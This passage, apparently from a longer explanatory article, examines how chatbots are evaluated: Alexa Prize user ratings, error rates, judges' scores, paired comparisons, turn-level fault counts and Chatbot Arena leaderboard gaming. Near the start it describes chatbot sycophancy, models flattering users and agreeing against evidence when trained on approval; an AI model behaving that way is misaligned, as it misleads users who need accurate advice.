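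Amazon restricted games, quizzes and strings of jokes, which shows that it did not regard higher ratings gained by these means as progress. Under the 2023 rules, it could suspend or disqualify a bot that broke these restrictions. But a rule can only exclude tricks that someone has noticed, and a model trained on ratings may learn others that are harder to describe.

Flattery has caused trouble in current chatbots. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot flatters users or agrees with them against the evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update made the model sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 language models, cites the episode.

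Training a chatbot on users' approval can teach it to flatter them. Many chatbots let users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single reply, which largely avoids having to divide one rating among many replies. But someone who shows a chatbot a weak business plan may still approve of praise and disapprove of an accurate warning. Collecting more votes would not correct this if most people react the same way, so developers also need a measure that flattery cannot raise, such as whether the advice was right.

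## Checking ratings against judges, error counts and paired comparisons

If public ratings measure real differences between the bots, other judges and methods should rank the bots similarly. Amazon tested this in 2017 with at least 2,000 Alexa users recruited to judge engagement. These users gave lower ratings than the public, averaging 2.4 against 3.0, but largely agreed with the public about which bots were better. Venkatesh and colleagues give the correlation between the two groups' ratings as 0.93 in a table and 0.90 in the text.

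Correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness. If the recruits' average rating for every bot had been exactly 0.6 lower, the correlation would have been 1. A bot's score therefore depended heavily on who rated it and what question they answered, but its position relative to the other bots depended much less on either.

If each data point was one of the fifteen bots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.93 runs from about 0.80 to 0.98. Chance explains some of the remaining disagreement. The recruits rated over 10,000 conversations, or about 670 per bot, so a standard deviation of 1.5 among individual ratings would give each bot's average a standard error of about 0.06. If the bots' true averages had a standard deviation of 0.25, even two groups with identical preferences would have produced a correlation of only about 0.97.

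But the fifteen bots varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely. Two groups of raters can agree about which bots barely work and still disagree about which of the three finalists is best.

The ratings from Amazon employees that year may come from the same data as the recruits' ratings, so it is safer to count the two as one check. Both had a correlation of 0.93 with the public's ratings and were on average 20% lower. This suggests that the employees and the recruits were the same people, but neither paper says so, and Ram and colleagues separately mention "engagement evaluators", whom they call a set of Alexa users.

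### Error rates and topics

Annotators provide a more independent check, because they can mark a faulty reply without having to say whether they enjoyed the conversation. In 2017, trained annotators marked replies that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. The response error rate is the share of a bot's replies that they marked:

response error rate = faulty replies / all replies.

Venkatesh and colleagues compared the ratings from the public and from the recruits with several measures of topics and with the error rate, which is the share of a bot's replies that were faulty.

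| Measure | Correlation with public ratings | Correlation with recruits' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Response error rate | −0.88 | −0.82 |
| Conversational depth | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Average topic frequency | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Coverage of different subjects | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Size of topic vocabulary | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Bots that made more errors had lower ratings. Across the fifteen bots, the correlation was −0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.96 to −0.67. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that users give poor ratings when replies are incoherent. That is probably true, but teams that are good at preventing errors may also be good at other things that could raise their ratings. Ram and colleagues found that work on users' experience of the conversation took the least effort and brought the largest gains. Teams that neglected it to concentrate on science were not among the top performers.

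Conversational depth is the average number of consecutive turns on the same subject. Amazon used software to sort each remark into one of 26 subjects, with 82.4% accuracy. If its errors were independent, the software would label every turn in a five-turn discussion correctly only 38% of the time (0.824⁵), and a single mistake could split the discussion in two. The measure is therefore rough. With only fifteen bots, a correlation of 0.73 also has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.90.

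The measures of topic variety had much weaker correlations with ratings. A user who spends twelve turns talking about films with a bot can't tell whether it could also have discussed politics. The bot's range could therefore hardly affect its rating for that conversation, although Amazon wanted bots that could talk about many subjects.

Venkatesh and colleagues treat the recruits' correlations of 0.42 and 0.40 as statistically significant and the public's 0.37 as not. They suggest that people judging engagement look for more variety. But across fifteen bots, a correlation must reach about 0.51 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for 0.42 would run from −0.12 to 0.77, so the difference between 0.37 and 0.42 means very little.

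All three labels would be right if there were about 25 to 28 data points, which is more than the number of bots. The researchers do not state how many data points they used. They may have counted each bot in more than one period, but a bot that is good in July is usually good in August, so treating the two results as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The intervals given here for fifteen bots would also no longer apply exactly.

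Error rates are also hard to compare between papers. Ram and colleagues report rates between 20.8% and 28.6% during the 2017 semifinals. Khatri and colleagues give 13.22% for a comparable period in 2017, and say the 2018 bots averaged nearly 20% lower by the end of their semifinals. The two papers must have used different bots, dates or methods of marking for 2017, so the size of the improvement in 2018 depends on which 2017 figure is right.

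Even in a single season, the share of bad replies depends on what annotators count as bad. Gabriel and colleagues report three sets of annotations for the 2018 winner that Amazon kept running in 2020. Annotators marked 10.9% of its replies as errors, put 22.5% in the two lowest quality classes, and judged 36% not coherent.

### A combined ranking that partly checked itself

Amazon also wanted a single ranking based on all its measures. Its "winners circle" method gave a bot a point for each measure on which it matched, within the margin of error, the two bots that the public rated highest. Those two bots automatically earned every point.

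Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate the method with ten measures and seven bots. Three of the measures are themselves average ratings, one each from the public, frequent users and the recruits. The last two columns of this table show the totals without some or all of these ratings.

| Bot | All ten measures | Without the public's rating | Without any ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
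| 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bot 3 ranks above bot 4 only because of its ratings, since bot 4 is ahead on the seven other measures. Bots 1 and 2 rank highest in any case, because their public ratings made them the standard for every measure.

The researchers found a correlation of 0.66 between the combined score and the public's ratings, and concluded that the score could stand in for ratings. But if they calculated the score as in the example, some correlation was inevitable. Suppose that the two highest-rated of fifteen bots get 10 points automatically, and the other thirteen get points at random, averaging 3.6 as in the example. If the bots' ratings follow a bell curve, the expected correlation between points and ratings is still about 0.5.

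Amazon also tried a version that chose the two best bots separately for each measure. This removes the automatic points, but the ratings are still one of the measures.

The combined score's correlation with user ratings, 0.66, is also weaker than that of the error rate alone. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a score that matched the ratings perfectly would add nothing to them. The combined score might have captured qualities that users missed, or it might have added noise. Amazon could have checked by testing whether the score predicted a separate measure, such as the judges' ranking in the final, better than the ratings did.

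### What the judges thought

Amazon published few of the judges' scores.

| Final | Winner | Second | Third | Winner's average conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.17 | – | – | 10 min 22 s |
| 2018 | 3.1 | – | – | 9 min 59 s |
| 2020 | 3.81 | 3.17 | 3.14 | – |
| 2021 | 3.28 | – | – | 14 min 14 s |

The figures come from Amazon's *University of Washington Students Win Inaugural Alexa Prize*, Amazon's announcement of the 2018 winner, Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize faculty advisors provide insights on the competition*, and Emory NLP. Amazon announced the 2023 winner without giving a score.

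Emory University's *Emory team makes finals in Amazon’s Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence* (2021) describes the 3.81 as an "average user rating", but it was almost certainly a score from the final. The same article gives Stanford's rating as 3.17, but the public's average rating for every finalist, including Stanford, was at least 3.56 in early June 2020.

The judges' ratings differed much more between bots than the public's did. The judges put Emory's Emora 0.64 ahead of Stanford's bot, while the public's ratings of all five finalists in June were within 0.17 of each other. The judges also ranked the bots differently. According to Hakkani-Tür, the public's top three in the 2020 semifinals were Alquist, Emora and Gunrock. Gunrock missed the top three in the final, although its team had reported an average public rating of 3.73 in June, which tied for the highest among the finalists.

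The public and the judges seem to have agreed in 2023. A member of GauchoChat's team said in Amazon's announcement that the bot "steadily achieved the first place on the user-rating leaderboard", and it then won the final.

Judges' scores come from very few conversations. In 2018, three interactors each had several conversations with every bot over two days, and three judges scored each conversation independently. If "several" meant four, each bot's score came from twelve conversations.

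If the judges' average score for a conversation has a standard deviation of 1.0, then with twelve conversations per bot, the gap between two bots would have a margin of error of 0.80, so even Emora's lead of 0.64 could be due to chance. With nineteen or more conversations per bot, that lead would exceed the margin of error. Separating second place from third in 2020, a gap of 0.03, would require more than 8,500 conversations per bot.

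The real margins of error may have been smaller, because every bot faced the same interactors and judges. A strict judge lowers every bot's score, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. But using the same people doesn't correct for a bot that happens to suit one interactor, such as one who loves films. With three interactors, such a match affects a third of the bot's conversations.

Conversation length in the final is also hard to interpret. In 2018, a conversation ended when a majority of the judges wanted it to, so its length depended on their patience rather than the user's. The average conversation in the 2021 final lasted 12 minutes 42 seconds, more than twice as long as in 2020, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its socialbot challenge to boost conversational AI*. Yet the winner's score was 0.53 lower than the year before. Hu and colleagues report that the longest 10% of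 the public's conversations with the 2021 finalists lasted more than 677 seconds at the end of the semifinals, down from 739 seconds a year earlier.

The judges' scores also lack a fixed reference point from year to year. Amazon kept a previous winner running among the bots the public talked to, but its accounts of the finals don't mention judges scoring a previous winner. The lower score in 2021 could therefore reflect either a stricter panel or a weaker winner.

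The finals used different raters and different conversations from the public ratings. Hu and colleagues changed only the raters, by having outside annotators score 930 conversations that users had already rated.

| Rating | Users | Outside annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 17% | 28% |
| 3 | 18% | 40% |
| 4 | 17% | 22% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
| Average | 3.37 | 2.84 |

The correlation between the annotators' scores and the users' ratings was 0.207, so the annotators' scores account for about 4% of the variation in the ratings. This is compatible with the recruits' correlation of 0.93, because that figure was calculated across bots rather than single conversations.

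The annotators also gave a 4 or 5 to 25% of the conversations, while users gave those ratings to 50%. If the judges in the finals were as strict as the annotators, the 4.0 average needed for the $1 million was much harder to reach than it would have been with ratings from the public.

### Asking the same person about both bots

Much of the trouble with ratings comes from comparing the scores of different people. One solution is to compare two bots using only scores from people who have tried both. A strict user may give them 2 and 3 while a generous user gives them 4 and 5, but both users prefer the second bot.

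In 2023, Amazon compared the socialbots in pairs because, as Johnston and colleagues write, average ratings contain various biases and "can be very noisy". For each pair, Amazon took the users who had rated both bots and counted how many had given the first bot the higher rating. If a user had rated a bot more than once, Amazon used the average of those ratings. A sign test then showed whether the count differed from the even split expected if users had no overall preference. Amazon used the result as one of several inputs when it compared the bots.

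If 100 users each prefer one of two bots, at least 61 must prefer the same one for the result to be significant. The test uses only which bot each user rated higher, so it needs no assumption about the distance between star ratings.

A paired comparison also measures something different from the average rating, because it counts how many users prefer each bot and ignores how strongly they prefer it. Suppose three users give bot A a 4 and bot B a 3, while two users give A a 1 and B a 5. Most users prefer A, but B has the higher average, 3.8 to 2.8. A company that wants to please as many people as possible might choose A, while one that wants to avoid terrible conversations would choose B.

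The result of a paired comparison can depend on how ties are counted. If 42 users prefer A, 30 prefer B and 28 rate them equally, A wins 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties but only 42% of all 100. A test that counted ties as failures to prefer A would therefore make B look better. Johnston and colleagues do not say how they handled ties.

The larger problem is finding enough people who have rated both bots. If Alexa chooses among nine bots at random, a user who rates two conversations has a 2 in 81 chance of rating both bots in a particular pair. Amazon would need about 4,000 such users to find 100 who had rated both. Those 100 would also be returning users, whose tastes may differ from those of people who try a socialbot once.

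Researchers can avoid the shortage by showing people two replies or two conversations side by side. Gabriel and colleagues gave crowd workers a conversation and two possible next replies, and asked which was more appropriate, with "not sure" as a third option. Researchers can easily collect many comparisons this way, but the workers, like the outside annotators, are judging someone else's conversation.

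### Counting faults turn by turn

Neither a rating nor a preference tells developers what to fix. For that, they need annotators to look for particular faults in each reply.

Khatri and colleagues had annotators answer five yes-or-no questions about each reply in around 15,000 conversations from the competition. The questions covered whether the reply was comprehensible, on topic, incorrect and interesting, and whether the user could naturally continue from it. Annotators found 80% of the replies comprehensible but only 16% interesting, so a bot that gave only comprehensible replies could still be uninteresting.

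At Emory University, Sarah Finch, James Finch and Jinho Choi developed a more detailed method in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2023). Annotators checked each reply for sixteen behaviours, such as self-contradiction, repetition, ignoring the user and showing empathy. The researchers tested the method on 400 conversations with four chatbots, and also collected 1-to-5 scores and paired comparisons. They found that counting behaviours measured separate aspects of quality better than the scores or comparisons did. Developers can also learn more from a rate of self-contradiction, which identifies a specific problem, than from an average consistency score of 3.2.

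Counting faults can also require fewer conversations. In the 2020 semifinals, the highest-rated bot had an error rate of 8.6%, compared with 10.9% for the 2018 winner. Researchers would need about 2,600 annotated replies per bot, or about 220 conversations of twelve replies each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting the best finalist's lead of 0.17 in user ratings that June would take about 1,200 rated conversations per bot.

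The figure of 220 is too low because errors cluster. A bot that misunderstands the subject may give several bad replies in a row. If replies in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.1, the figure would rise to about 460. Counting errors also requires someone to read and label thousands of replies, while the public's ratings cost Amazon little once the system was running.

The best method also depends on how the bots differ. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), Smith, Hsu and colleagues compared five ways for crowd workers to judge chatbots. Workers rated one bot after each reply, rated it at the end of the conversation, chose between two bots' replies at each turn, or chose between two complete conversations. In the fifth method, workers also chose between two complete conversations, but each bot had produced its conversation by talking to itself.

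No method was best at detecting every difference. Choosing between replies at each turn worked well when only one model had received additional training on conversations, a difference that is often visible in a single reply. Comparing complete conversations worked better for models that differed in typical reply length, which becomes clear only over several turns. Rating one bot at a time worked somewhat better for models that differed mainly in size. A team that finds no difference with one method may therefore have used the wrong method for the change it made.

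### Public votes on language models

The best-known recent use of paired comparison is Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on language models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote.

The site turns the votes into a score for each model. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B, leaving out ties, is

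1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two models' scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

This design solves several problems that affected the socialbots' ratings. Each vote compares two answers to the same question from the same person, so differences in strictness and mood largely cancel out. Voters can still choose between two answers that would both have received five stars. Rising expectations don't put newer models at a disadvantage, because the same voters judge both models in each comparison.

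Paired comparisons can still be misleading if the voters are not representative of all users. Suppose that half of all users are programmers, who prefer model A to model B 40% of the time, and the other half prefer A 70% of the time. A would win 55% of the votes if everyone voted. If 80% of the voters were programmers, A would win only 46% and appear to be the worse model.

Voters also choose the questions, and some leave without voting. Those who vote may prefer an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or flattering. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, and it works less well when a voter can recognise a model by its style.

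Companies can also influence the results by choosing what to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues report that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than 30%. A company can use this data to train models on the kinds of questions voters ask.

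Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score, even if all the versions are equally good. If each version gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 such scores would typically be about 22 points too high.

The site's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that it was not unfair if one company submitted more models than another. The open invitation gives every company the same rules, but those that submit more models still have an advantage. The 22 points came from luck, so collecting new votes after the release and ignoring the earlier ones would remove that gain.

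New votes would not remove the advantage of a version that appeals more to the site's voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, which ranked near the top of the leaderboard. The version Meta released for public download ranked far lower when the site tested it.
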